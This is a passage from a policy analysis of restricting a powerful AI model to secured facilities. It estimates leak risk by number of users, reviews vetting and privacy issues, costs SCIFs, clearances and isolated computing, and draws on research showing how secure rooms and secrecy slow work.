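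| Users | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

As long as the risk of a leak is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of users. Removing 90% of users therefore reduces the risk about as much as controls that prevent 90% of leaks. A manager can cut the user list in an afternoon, though the NSA's experience suggests that it will grow back. Nobody has shown that any set of controls is that effective. At a facility with 100,000 users, controls that prevented half of all leaks would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 63% to 39%.

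The assumption that users behave independently is doubtful. An unpopular war or a round of redundancies can anger many people at once, and a shared weakness such as an unguarded USB port tempts everyone who knows about it. One leaker may also inspire others.

Such links make leaks cluster. Suppose that no one leaks in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth every user is ten times as likely to leak, so the average is unchanged. With 100,000 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 63% to about 10%, but the bad year brings ten leaks on average. With 1,000 users, the yearly chance hardly changes. The formula can therefore greatly overstate how often a large facility will have a leak, and it doesn't account for the risk that several may happen together.

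Users also differ in how likely they are to leak. This alone barely affects the estimate, because the total risk depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual risks. But a facility that expands will usually admit its most trusted and most necessary users first, so the next 10,000 may be riskier. A foreign intelligence service makes this worse because it can search the whole list of users for the person easiest to recruit.

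The formula counts leaks without measuring the harm they do. Someone who reveals one browser flaw counts the same as someone who copies the weights. Compartments and limits on outgoing data may therefore make the average leak much less damaging without changing the yearly percentage.

### Vetting people at AI companies

AI companies would have to apply these controls to an unusually international workforce. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology research cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). US clearances are normally open only to citizens. Some of these researchers are citizens, so the 70% figure overstates how many that rule would exclude, but investigators find it harder to check the background of someone who grew up in a country such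 as China than of someone who grew up in the United States.

The government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. One provision in US arms-export rules already lets a company screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, without treating nationality alone as a bar. Even with such screening, a company might have to keep Chinese nationals away from tests designed to elicit information about weapons, because the government's policy is to deny them licences for military technical data.

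Companies also lack the government's legal power to investigate. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counterintelligence findings.

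A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, may offer a way around this, since it lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of government assistance to AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but wrongly suspected employees would have little to challenge. As the polygraph example shows, they could easily outnumber the real spies.

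Thiergart and colleagues try to build the nearest private equivalent of a clearance system. Their draft SL5 standard puts every position into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), depending on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure:

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
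| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel, acknowledgement of two-person control |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, the most intensive monitoring | Special rules for those who handle weights, restrictions after leaving |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The questionnaire is modeled on the one for government clearances but relies on sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough to stop the best foreign intelligence services, and say companies may need government help or new legislation. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring.

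The draft suits a company where only a few people have custody of the weights much better than a facility with many users. Any computer with a network path to the protected model must be in a secured "Red Zone". Only people at SenL-5, the highest level of vetting, may enter one without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. If a government applied these rules to facility-only use, the engineer working on the browser would need SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort, despite never touching the weights. Nevo's argument that strict rules need to affect only small groups would no longer hold.

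### Objections about talent, privacy and dissent

Strict controls may drive away the people a facility most needs. At the top level of the RAND scheme, staff could not work on protected techniques remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on federal jobs rather than go through vetting, which is a less drastic demand. AI researchers have many other potential employers, and China actively recruits them.

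Supporters of vetting can reply, as Nevo does, that only a few jobs need the harshest rules, but this argument is stronger for a company's own staff than for a facility's customers. Experts in the RAND study generally accepted that strong security was both necessary and costly, whichever point they stressed. They disagreed about whether particular secrets justified that cost.

The privacy objection is strongest when checks cover people's lives outside work. Besides foreign contacts and travel, the stricter levels of the RAND scheme cover relationships and social media posts. Mistakes can also end careers. Before Congress restricted polygraph tests by private employers, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing one, according to Senate testimony cited by Mother Jones. An employer can reduce the intrusion by instead monitoring what people do on the facility's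 own computers, where they have little reason to expect privacy, and can limit the harm from mistakes by letting them contest a finding before they lose access. But monitoring at work would miss a meeting with a foreign agent, so this compromise gives up some security.

Controls that stop spies can also stop whistleblowers. An employee who believes a company is hiding a dangerous test result may need to show somebody the evidence, and a monitoring system may not be able to distinguish this from theft. Stronger controls at the NSA might have kept the public from learning about its unauthorised collection of phone records.

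Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a security measure and include it from the second of their five levels, but they give no evidence of how many leaks it prevents. Someone with a safe way to report wrongdoing has less reason to take files to a newspaper, though this protection would do nothing about people who sell secrets for money. It would also work poorly if employees had to report to the managers they were accusing. They would have more reason to trust a channel to an outside body, such as a regulator or an inspector general, whose staff the facility had already cleared to see the evidence.

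## What buildings, clearances and computing would cost

A government could probably afford to restrict 1,000 users of an AI model to secured facilities, at a cost of between $5 million and $56 million a year. With 100,000 users, it would run short of accredited rooms before money. With a million, it would also have to vet as many people as now apply for clearances in about two years. These estimates are rough because the US government publishes what it charges for a background investigation, but not what it usually pays for a SCIF (a room accredited for handling classified intelligence) or how long accreditation takes.

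### Rooms

Large SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot to build, and small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000, according to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026). Plante Moran is a consulting firm with a stake in such projects, but the trade magazine article *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, in Area Development, gives a similar range of $350 to $1,000. These totals include some costs that any office building would have. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports that security alone adds at least $50 per square foot for basic protection and $1,000 or more at the high end.

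There is no standard official price for a secured facility. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the local cost of an ordinary administrative building and adds a factor for each security feature. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Congress ordered every intelligence agency to estimate the cost of making its SCIFs comply with ICD 705, which suggests lawmakers didn't have a reliable figure.

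The standard is also getting stricter. In 2025, ODNI was revising it for the first time since 2010, and Area Development expected more protection against radio eavesdropping. Contractors generally have four or five years to comply. Some existing rooms may not be secure enough to keep a contract or attract a new tenant, according to Bisnow's property-market article *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*. A large AI programme would have to compete with these upgrades for the same specialist builders.

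The wait for a secured facility may be a bigger problem than the price. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2025, *Report on Delays in Accreditation of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, called for the Pentagon to report the average accreditation time and list requests pending for more than 30 days. The average does not seem to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* describes building a classified facility as "a multiyear endeavor" for small companies and universities. It cites a survey of over 800 companies in which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government.

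ClearanceJobs describes a "Catch-22" for small contractors, who can't win classified work without a SCIF and can't justify building one without the work. Facility-only use would create a similar problem for a small software maker, which would have to pay for a secured room before knowing whether the model would find anything in its code.

### Clearances

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, set the price of a top secret investigation at $5,890 for the year that began in October 2026 (DCSA, 2025). The Defense Department pays $6,240, which includes the decision on whether the person is eligible for a clearance. It pays $735 for the equivalent service at the secret level, and about $95 per person a year for continuous vetting. An investigation that has to cover time abroad costs $990 more, and many AI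 researchers would probably need one.

A contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a first top secret clearance, ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A secret clearance takes 197 days, which is only about a fifth less, though its fee is almost 90% lower.

The government as a whole is faster. The Performance Accountability Council reported an average of 148 days for the fastest 90% of cases for high-risk positions in early 2026, about twice its target of 75. All these times are uncertain because *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found significant reliability problems in the data.

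The United States has a large reserve of vetted people. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 4.2 million in 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022). ClearanceJobs also reported that Defense Department data showed roughly 5.5 million eligible people by early fiscal year 2026, over 3 million of whom were not in a job that used their clearance. Many of these are former soldiers and officials. An AI programme could recruit from them, but most are not the engineers who maintain browsers.

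### Computing behind an air gap

The largest announced investment in classified computing comes from Amazon, which plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. Amazon expected to start building in 2026. Some of the capacity will be in its top secret and secret regions, and some will be in GovCloud, which handles sensitive unclassified work. Amazon has not said how it will divide the total between them.

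Amazon's plan would cost about $38,500 per kilowatt, or $7,700 a year over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips. That excludes electricity and staff. Estimates for ordinary AI data centres in 2025 ranged from roughly $35,000 to $60,000 per kilowatt, so Amazon's figure isn't evidence of a large premium for security.

The extra cost of isolation comes mainly from idle chips. A closed network can't sell its spare capacity to customers in other time zones while American users sleep, as a public service can, so it needs more chips to give each user the same speed at busy times.

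### A formula for the cost per user

The yearly cost of confining one user is roughly:

(*B* ÷ *L* + *R*) ÷ *N* + *V* + *K*

*B* is the cost of construction, *L* the number of years the building lasts and *R* the yearly running cost. Dividing by *N*, the number of users, gives each user's share of the building. *V* is the yearly cost of a user's clearance and *K* is the yearly extra cost of isolated computing. The easiest way to work the formula is for a single desk, with *N* as the number of people who share it:

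| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space per desk, including corridors | 100 square feet | 200 square feet |
| Construction per square foot | $350 | $1,000 |
| Construction per desk | $35,000 | $200,000 |
| Years before replacement or major refit | 20 | 10 |
| Construction per desk per year | $1,750 | $20,000 |
| Running costs per desk per year | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Clearance per user per year | $1,340 | $3,210 |
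| Extra computing per user per year | $385 | $7,700 |

The construction prices, clearance fees and cost per kilowatt come from the sources above, and the other inputs are assumptions. Running costs are the least certain. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. If each costs $100,000 a year, the post adds $10,000 per desk each year in a 50-desk facility but $1,000 in a 500-desk one. Security officers, network administrators and maintenance add further costs.

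The low clearance figure is based on a user staying for five years after a top secret investigation, and the high figure is based on two years. The light user needs a tenth of a kilowatt of computing capacity on average. The heavy user, who runs AI agents all day, needs two kilowatts, which is about what one top AI chip uses with its share of cooling and networking. The estimate counts half of this capacity as extra, assuming that a public service could sell the other half to someone else.

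Sharing desks across shifts lowers the cost considerably:

| Users per desk | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| One | $8,500 | $56,000 |
| Two | $5,100 | $33,000 |
| Three | $4,000 | $26,000 |

The second and third users save less than the table shows if the facility hires more security staff for them, as it probably should, given how poorly Teixeira's unit supervised its night shift. Sharing does not reduce the cost of clearances, but it would spread the computing over more of the day and leave fewer chips idle, a saving the table omits. Engineers who need the model only one day a week could share a desk without anybody working at night.

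Official spending gives a rough check on these figures. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system, estimated that in fiscal year 2017 classification security cost the government $18.39 billion and industry $1.49 billion. Together, that is about $4,700 for each of the 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information, which is close to the low estimate. But many of them rarely enter a SCIF, so the cost for someone who works in one every day must be higher.

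Physical security and personnel vetting together made up about a quarter of the government's total. Classified information systems cost $6.59 billion, and security management and planning cost $5.45 billion. A budget for an AI facility that covered only physical security and vetting would therefore probably be much too small.

These appear to be the last official totals of their kind. The office warned that nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' figures. Its next report left out much of the data in earlier ones (Unredacted, *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President*, 2019). In a memo for fiscal year 2020, ISOO (2020) waived the form agencies used to estimate their costs.

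### From a thousand users to a million

The low case below puts two light users at each desk, and the high case gives every heavy user a separate desk. The row on vetting assumes that nobody has a clearance. It uses a rate of 10,000 new applications a week, which David Cattler, then DCSA's director, gave in The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem*.

| | 1,000 users | 100,000 users | 1 million users |
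|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $18 million to $200 million | $1.8 billion to $20 billion | $18 billion to $200 billion |
| Total cost per year | $5 million to $56 million | $0.5 billion to $5.6 billion | $5 billion to $56 billion |
| Floor space, in square feet | 50,000 to 200,000 | 5 million to 20 million | 50 million to 200 million |
| Equivalent in new vetting applications | Half a day | 10 weeks | Nearly 2 years |
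| Computing capacity | 0.1 to 2 megawatts | 10 to 200 megawatts | 0.1 to 2 gigawatts |
| What runs short first | Rooms, for users outside government | Rooms | Rooms, then vetting |

The cost per user would change as the programme grew. Large buildings cost less per square foot, but a programme for a million people would push up the wages of cleared builders, guards and administrators.

With 1,000 users, a government agency whose staff already have clearances and secured rooms could start almost at once. A browser maker's engineers would wait about eight months for top secret clearances and longer for a new building, so secured rooms are the main obstacle even at this size. If an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year, working in a secured facility would add a manageable 2% to 22% to that cost, not counting any work lost to slower conditions.

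**100,000 users** would be less than 2% of the people whom the Defense Department counts as eligible, and new applicants would add only ten weeks' worth of ordinary applications. The rooms would need 5 to 20 million square feet, compared with about 6.5 million in the Pentagon. The number of existing SCIFs is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much space is spare. But Bisnow cites a 2024 estimate by Polaris Market Research that the world market for SCIFs was worth $4.1 billion, about 40% of it in North America. If that is yearly spending, even the low case would take slightly more than a year of North American construction, and the high case about 12 years.

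For **one million users**, the low case would take over ten years of North American construction on the same estimate. Vetting would also become a severe limit. DCSA had over 152,000 investigations pending in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, up from 98,000 in January, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and a million more would make that queue over seven times as long. This comparison may understate the problem, since many of the applications Cattler counted were presumably for simpler checks than a top secret investigation.

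Whether chips run short depends on how people use the model. A million light users would need about a tenth of a gigawatt, a small part of Amazon's planned capacity. A million engineers running agents all day would need two gigawatts, more than the whole plan. In the high case, the government would also have to spend $56 billion a year, about three times what it spent protecting all its classified information in 2017.

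More than a billion people use AI. Restricting all of them to secured facilities would cost at least $5 trillion a year at the low rate, or about a sixth of US economic output. The number of people with US security clearances is only about half of one percent of the number of users. Facility-only use is therefore possible only for a small minority of users, or for models that the public doesn't use.

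### What could ease the shortages

Sharing rooms between companies would help most if there were a few thousand users. In September 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced the Secure Space Network, a plan to build about 50 mobile SCIFs and place them at military bases and business centres across the country. The department has not said how many people each will hold. If each were the size of a 40-foot shipping container, it would have about 320 square feet of floor, enough for three desks at the spacing in the low case. Fifty would hold about 150 desks and serve about 300 users in two shifts.

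In *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*, Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) point out that a company needs a facility clearance before its staff can do classified work anywhere, including in the mobile rooms. The government or a cleared prime contractor has to sponsor the application, and foreign ownership can disqualify the company. DCSA currently aims to finish the vetting for 90% of facility clearances within 14 days, but a browser maker with no government contract may never find a sponsor. Burkhart and colleagues add that it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use the rooms. A government that wanted to confine a commercial AI model could write separate rules for who may enter, provided it did not classify the model or its answers.

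Private operators could build more commercial shared facilities in the hope of earning rent. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a pilot programme for such facilities and said it would cost the Defense Department nothing. It also noted that Congress had supported the idea in laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but that there had been little measurable progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To accelerate accreditation and access to sensitive compartmented information facilities for industry* (2025), a bill from November of that year, takes up the idea again. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bill includes a proposal to treat shared commercial facilities as valid workplaces for all types of classified work that the Defense Department authorises, and a study of letting trained military staff review construction plans.

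A new, lighter class of secure room would save more time than money. Adding basic security to an existing office at $50 per square foot would cost $5,000 for a desk with 100 square feet of space. Over 20 years, that is $250 a year, compared with $1,750 a year for new construction in the low case. The operator would still pay for guards, administrators and clearances, so if two people shared a desk, the annual cost per person would fall only from about $5,100 to $4,350. The rooms could open sooner because companies could convert offices they already have and have their own security officers approve them, as the draft SL5 standard allows. The rooms would have weaker protection against eavesdropping, but that may be an acceptable risk for people who use the model through a screen, if the weights stay in a more secure building elsewhere.

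One way to speed up vetting is to let people start work on a preliminary determination, which takes a few weeks and relies on partial checks. About 80% of federal workers who go through vetting can do this, according to the Performance Accountability Council. This is reasonable for many jobs but riskier for someone about to use a model with its safeguards off. Hiring more investigators would not be enough for contractors, because the decision now takes longer than the investigation. Automating decisions on simple cases may help more, and 39 agencies already do this. Congress has also told ODNI to study whether people who left an intelligence agency within the past five years could regain access with a written statement and a records check. Customers can pay DCSA 8% extra for priority, but when everyone is waiting for the same investigators, this mostly shifts the delay to other customers.

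## How much closed facilities slow the work done in them

People do some work more slowly inside a secured facility, and never start other work because getting in is too much trouble. The cost of rooms, clearances and computing doesn't include these losses. Research on confidential census records, dangerous germs and wartime inventions gives some idea of their size. Economists used confidential data less than half as much when the nearest secure room was 50 miles away. Anthrax and Ebola research cost two to five times as much per published paper after the United States tightened its security laws, though the laws were only part of the reason. These studies did not involve AI models or compare how long the same task took inside and outside a closed room, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of restricting AI use to secured facilities.

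### Economists near and far from a secure room

The Census Bureau opened its research data centres at different universities over 25 years, so Nagaraj and Tranchero could compare economists whose university gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. They followed 10,060 economists who work mainly with data, from 1990 to 2019. They adjusted for lasting differences between individuals and for trends among universities of similar rank.

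The timing of the openings was partly accidental. It depended on who campaigned for a centre, changes in university leadership, and the National Science Foundation's wish to spread the centres around the country. Publication rates also showed no unusual rise before a centre opened, which makes it more likely that the centre caused the increases that followed:

| Yearly output per economist | Average | Increase with a centre on campus |
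|---|---|---|
| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | 0.006 (about 117%) |
| Papers in leading journals | 0.126 | 0.023 (18%) |
| Papers cited in policy documents | 0.252 | 0.036 (14%) |

Economists who worked mainly on theory, and so had little use for the data, showed no gain.

Most of the extra papers in leading journals did not use the confidential data. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used it, the increase shrank by only about a fifth. The increase was absent in departments where few people worked in the centres, so they think the other researchers picked up questions and methods from colleagues who did. An AI facility that stopped its users from discussing their work would lose much of this benefit.

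Even moderate distances put researchers off. Several administrators said that a one-hour commute was enough to stop a researcher from applying. Peter Klenow of Stanford, about 40 miles from the centre at Berkeley, told Nagaraj and Tranchero that he probably would not have started his best-known project without a co-author at Berkeley. The resulting paper, on wasted resources in Chinese and Indian manufacturing, had been cited in over 640 policy documents by 2019.

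Economists with money could send research assistants to a centre instead of going themselves. Most data users based more than five miles from a centre had outside funding. Those whose universities did not help run a centre usually also paid a fee of $15,000 to $20,000 a year. Some researchers turned to data that were easier to get, from countries such as Germany and the Netherlands.

Economists with a centre on campus still had to pass security checks, work at its terminals and wait for output review. The comparison therefore measures the effect of distance from a secure room, but not how much more people would do if they didn't need one. Besides saving travel time, a nearby centre makes people aware of the data. Klenow's co-author, Chang-Tai Hsieh, learned from a graduate student what the Berkeley centre offered, years after it had opened.

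Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) found in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that only 589 of the 91,570 economics papers published by US-based researchers from 1991 to 2019 used the confidential microdata. Those papers were 50% more likely to appear in one of the top five journals than other papers by the same author. Such low use of valuable data suggests that the access rules kept some researchers away, though most economists may have had no need for the data.

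The users were also more established. Among papers that used the data, 59% had an author who had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38% of other papers, and 42% had an author from a top-ten department, compared with 35%. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because experienced economists may have more ideas that need confidential data. But a similar pattern would be a problem for software security. A large browser company could send an engineer to a distant facility every week, but a volunteer who maintains a small program that millions of computers depend on probably could not travel there that often.

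### Anthrax, Ebola and a germ outside the rules

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for research on germs and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories had to register with the government, let it check their staff and keep the material secure. In 2010, Dias and colleagues published a comparison of research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover, as a control. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their results in papers per million dollars of research funding:

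| Germ | Covered by the laws | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control germ also became more expensive, so something besides the security laws was raising costs. Dividing the cost increases for anthrax and Ebola by the control's increase removes the effect of anything that raised costs equally for all three, leaving a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

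Even these figures probably overstate the effect of security, because the government was also spending much more on research into biological weapons. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, but funding rose faster. A sudden increase in funding can lower the number of papers per million dollars without any new rules. Suppose a field has $1 million and publishes 17 papers. It then gets another $9 million, which goes mostly to new laboratories, training and difficult animal experiments and yields only 13 more papers. The field now publishes 30 papers for $10 million, or three per million, the same as anthrax after 2002. Comparison with the control germ corrects for this only if funding for that germ jumped in the same way.

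Morse similarly objects that Dias and colleagues did not allow for changes in the kind of research or for the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The objection is sound, though Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules in the 1990s and may have been inclined to defend them. The difference between the two germs also supports it, since the same laws covered both but the cost per paper rose more than twice as much for anthrax as for Ebola. This may be partly because Ebola laboratories already worked under very strict conditions, so the new laws changed less for them.

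Interviews give better evidence that the rules themselves slowed researchers. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the analysis, said that every researcher she spoke to complained about paperwork (Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Some told her it doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory, and they spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said she had waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By the time of the study, new staff were waiting six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where they trained.

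Despite the laws, anthrax and Ebola research attracted many new scientists, though a lot of them soon left, and it spread to more institutions. Collaboration with foreign scientists fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. In a later survey cited by Morse, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these germs. A field can therefore grow under strict security with enough funding, even though each result costs more.

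Some delays in these laboratories come from protecting the staff. At the highest containment level, scientists wear sealed suits with their own air supply and take a chemical shower on the way out. Entering takes at least 15 minutes and leaving about 20, according to Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. Thick gloves make simple jobs, such as labelling tubes, much harder. An engineer in a SCIF has none of these problems but would face a similarly long wait for permission, because some of the laboratory scientists need the same top secret investigation as a SCIF's users.

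### Secrecy and the work of outsiders

People outside a facility also lose when its results stay inside. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 patent applications. An order stopped the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. Almost all the orders ended together on 30 November 1945, so an order could have lasted anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when the inventor had applied.

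Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. He measured the gap between secret and public patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap differed for inventions that had been secret for longer. Comparing secret patents directly with public ones would have been misleading, because officials tended to choose the more important inventions to keep secret.

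Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average. Among inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, although inventors eventually returned to the ideas.

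Gross found no such loss for the government's research contractors, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. If that is why, an AI facility might avoid some of the damage by letting vetted users read one another's findings. An engineer who finds a flaw in one browser could then warn engineers working on another without publishing anything. But more people would know about each finding, which would increase the risk of a leak.

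Companies also changed what they worked on. Those that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those with no government research contract. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely, because relying on trade secrets would have been easier for large companies, where the effect was weaker. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues contained almost none of the new technical terms from secret patents.

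The policy does seem to have kept the inventions secret, because new terms from secret patents became common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended. Inventors could still work wherever they liked, so Gross's findings apply to withholding results, not to requiring people to work in closed buildings. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a facility whose reviewers refused to release many of its findings.

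### Moving work out of the secure room

One way to reduce the delays is to do less of the work inside the facility. Shurtleff and colleagues explain that scientists at the highest containment level prepare whatever they can in an ordinary laboratory and carry in tubes that are already labelled. Users of a confined AI model could prepare in a similar way. The browser engineer could collect the source code, write the test programs and plan the questions at an ordinary desk, then use the secured terminal only for the search.

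In *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) concluded that intelligence agencies could benefit from moving some unclassified work out of secure facilities (SCIFs), with the most suitable tasks varying by agency. They expected the benefits to include easier access to outside experts. They based their conclusions on research on remote work, a review of seven federal agencies and interviews with staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. This type of evidence can help identify work that doesn't need a SCIF, but it can't show how much faster people would do that work elsewhere.

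The pandemic forced agencies to try working outside SCIFs. INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life* argues that people did some of the work successfully this way. INSA is an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, and it has a reason to favour flexibility because its members want to recruit more easily. But the State Department's intelligence bureau found that remote access to its more highly classified material would be difficult to set up, according to Federal News Network's *DoD, IC juggling telework, workforce flexibilities to accomplish classified work*. Agencies that needed SCIFs mostly relied on flexible hours and having staff take turns in the rooms.

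Secure remote access removes the need to travel to a facility. Nagaraj and Tranchero report that some countries, especially in northern Europe, let approved researchers analyse confidential records through an encrypted connection or a special device that checks their identity biometrically. The US Census Bureau began a remote-access pilot in 2019 for projects that did not use tax records, and expanded it during the pandemic. Papers from the pilot came out too late to be included in their study.

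Their results still suggest that, if use more than halves at 50 miles, remote access could roughly double it for people who live that far away. The gain might be smaller, because a remote connection doesn't provide the colleagues and conversations that a local centre does. Remote access would also leave approval, vetting and output review in place. For a confined AI model, it would save users the most time but give up the main protection of a closed room, since nobody could stop a user from photographing the screen.

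### When a visit saves time

An illustrative calculation shows which tasks would be worth taking to a facility. Suppose a visit costs two hours for travel, entry checks and waiting for a desk. It saves time only if

time without the model − time with the model > time for the visit

Suppose also that the model cuts the time for any task by 60%:

| Work done in one visit | Without the model | With the model | Visit | Net saving |
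|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long task | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| One short task | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours | A loss of 84 minutes |
| Four short tasks | 4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes | 2 hours | 24 minutes |

The model is equally helpful in all three cases, but a trip for one task saves time only if the task would take more than 3 hours and 20 minutes without the model. Users could save up short tasks for a single visit, as in the last row, but some answers would then arrive days late. Many users would probably stop asking quick questions. An engineer who asks a model 20 questions a day and saves five minutes on each gains 100 minutes a day, but no single question is worth a trip.

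People who already work in the building lose almost no time to travel. This is one reason the scientists at Los Alamos could start using OpenAI's model so quickly, and why we can learn little from their experience about customers who would have to travel.

If the lack of web access and the extra paperwork doubled the time needed for work inside the room, as some anthrax and Ebola researchers said had happened to them, the four hours with the model would become eight. The visit would add two more, for a total of ten, so using the model would save no time on the long task.

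The best alternative outside the facility matters just as much. Engineers would normally compare the confined model with a public one, rather than with working unaided. If a public model cuts a ten-hour task to five hours, the confined model saves only one more hour, which isn't worth a two-hour visit. The facility would then attract mainly people with problems that public models cannot solve or refuse to help with. The time a visit takes may hardly matter to them. For example, an engineer who can find a dangerous flaw only with the confined model might gladly spend a whole day getting to the facility.

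### Agents that need live tools

AI agents could make closed facilities more practical, because they can work for long periods without anybody watching. Suppose a job would take an engineer 40 hours, but an agent can do it with three hours of the engineer's attention, spread over three visits. If the trips add six hours, the engineer still saves 31. Those trips wouldn't be worthwhile for a few quick questions.

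On an isolated network, an agent can spend far longer waiting for missing software components than computing. Suppose a job needs two hours of computing, but the agent discovers, one after another, that it lacks three components. If staff take an eight-hour working day to check and import each one, the job takes 26 working hours. A model twice as fast would reduce that only to 25. An engineer who predicted all three needs and requested the components together could finish the job in ten hours. If the components were already in a local library, it would take two.

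Local copies of a browser's code go out of date especially fast when its developers change the code many times a day. A fix the agent writes for last week's version may not fit today's, so the engineer may have to adapt it outside the facility without the model's help.

Some tools are no longer useful when they are copied into a closed facility. An agent there cannot check whether a real website still works after a repair, order a chemical for an experiment or ask a program's author what a line of code is for. Staff can build a simulated website, but it may behave differently from the real one. Otherwise a person has to carry out those steps outside and bring back the results, so the slowest part of the job once again depends on people.

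Engineers also can't check on an agent from home. If it misunderstands its instructions an hour after they leave, it may waste the whole night or stop until they return. A facility could employ a few operators to watch many agents, but they would need to know each job well enough to correct mistakes. They would also see several users' work, which would weaken the compartments.

### How far AI research might slow

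The germ research also allows a rough calculation for AI companies. After the correction for the control germ, the cost per paper rose by a factor of 1.5 for Ebola and 3.7 for anthrax. The middle column below uses the researchers' complaint that their work took twice as long. It treats all three figures as multiples of the time that a piece of work takes, and assumes that the rules affect only part of a company's research:

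| Share of the research under strict rules | Affected work takes 1.5 times as long | Twice as long | 3.7 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% less output | 9% less | 21% less |
| 50% | 20% less | 33% less | 57% less |
| All of it | 33% less | 50% less | 73% less |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Cost per paper is a poor stand-in for time, and the surge in funding probably accounts for much of the anthrax figure. AI researchers also spend some time waiting for computers to finish training or testing a model. Security rules wouldn't lengthen that wait, so the real slowdown could be smaller. It could be larger if researchers had to wait for approvals while expensive chips stood idle.

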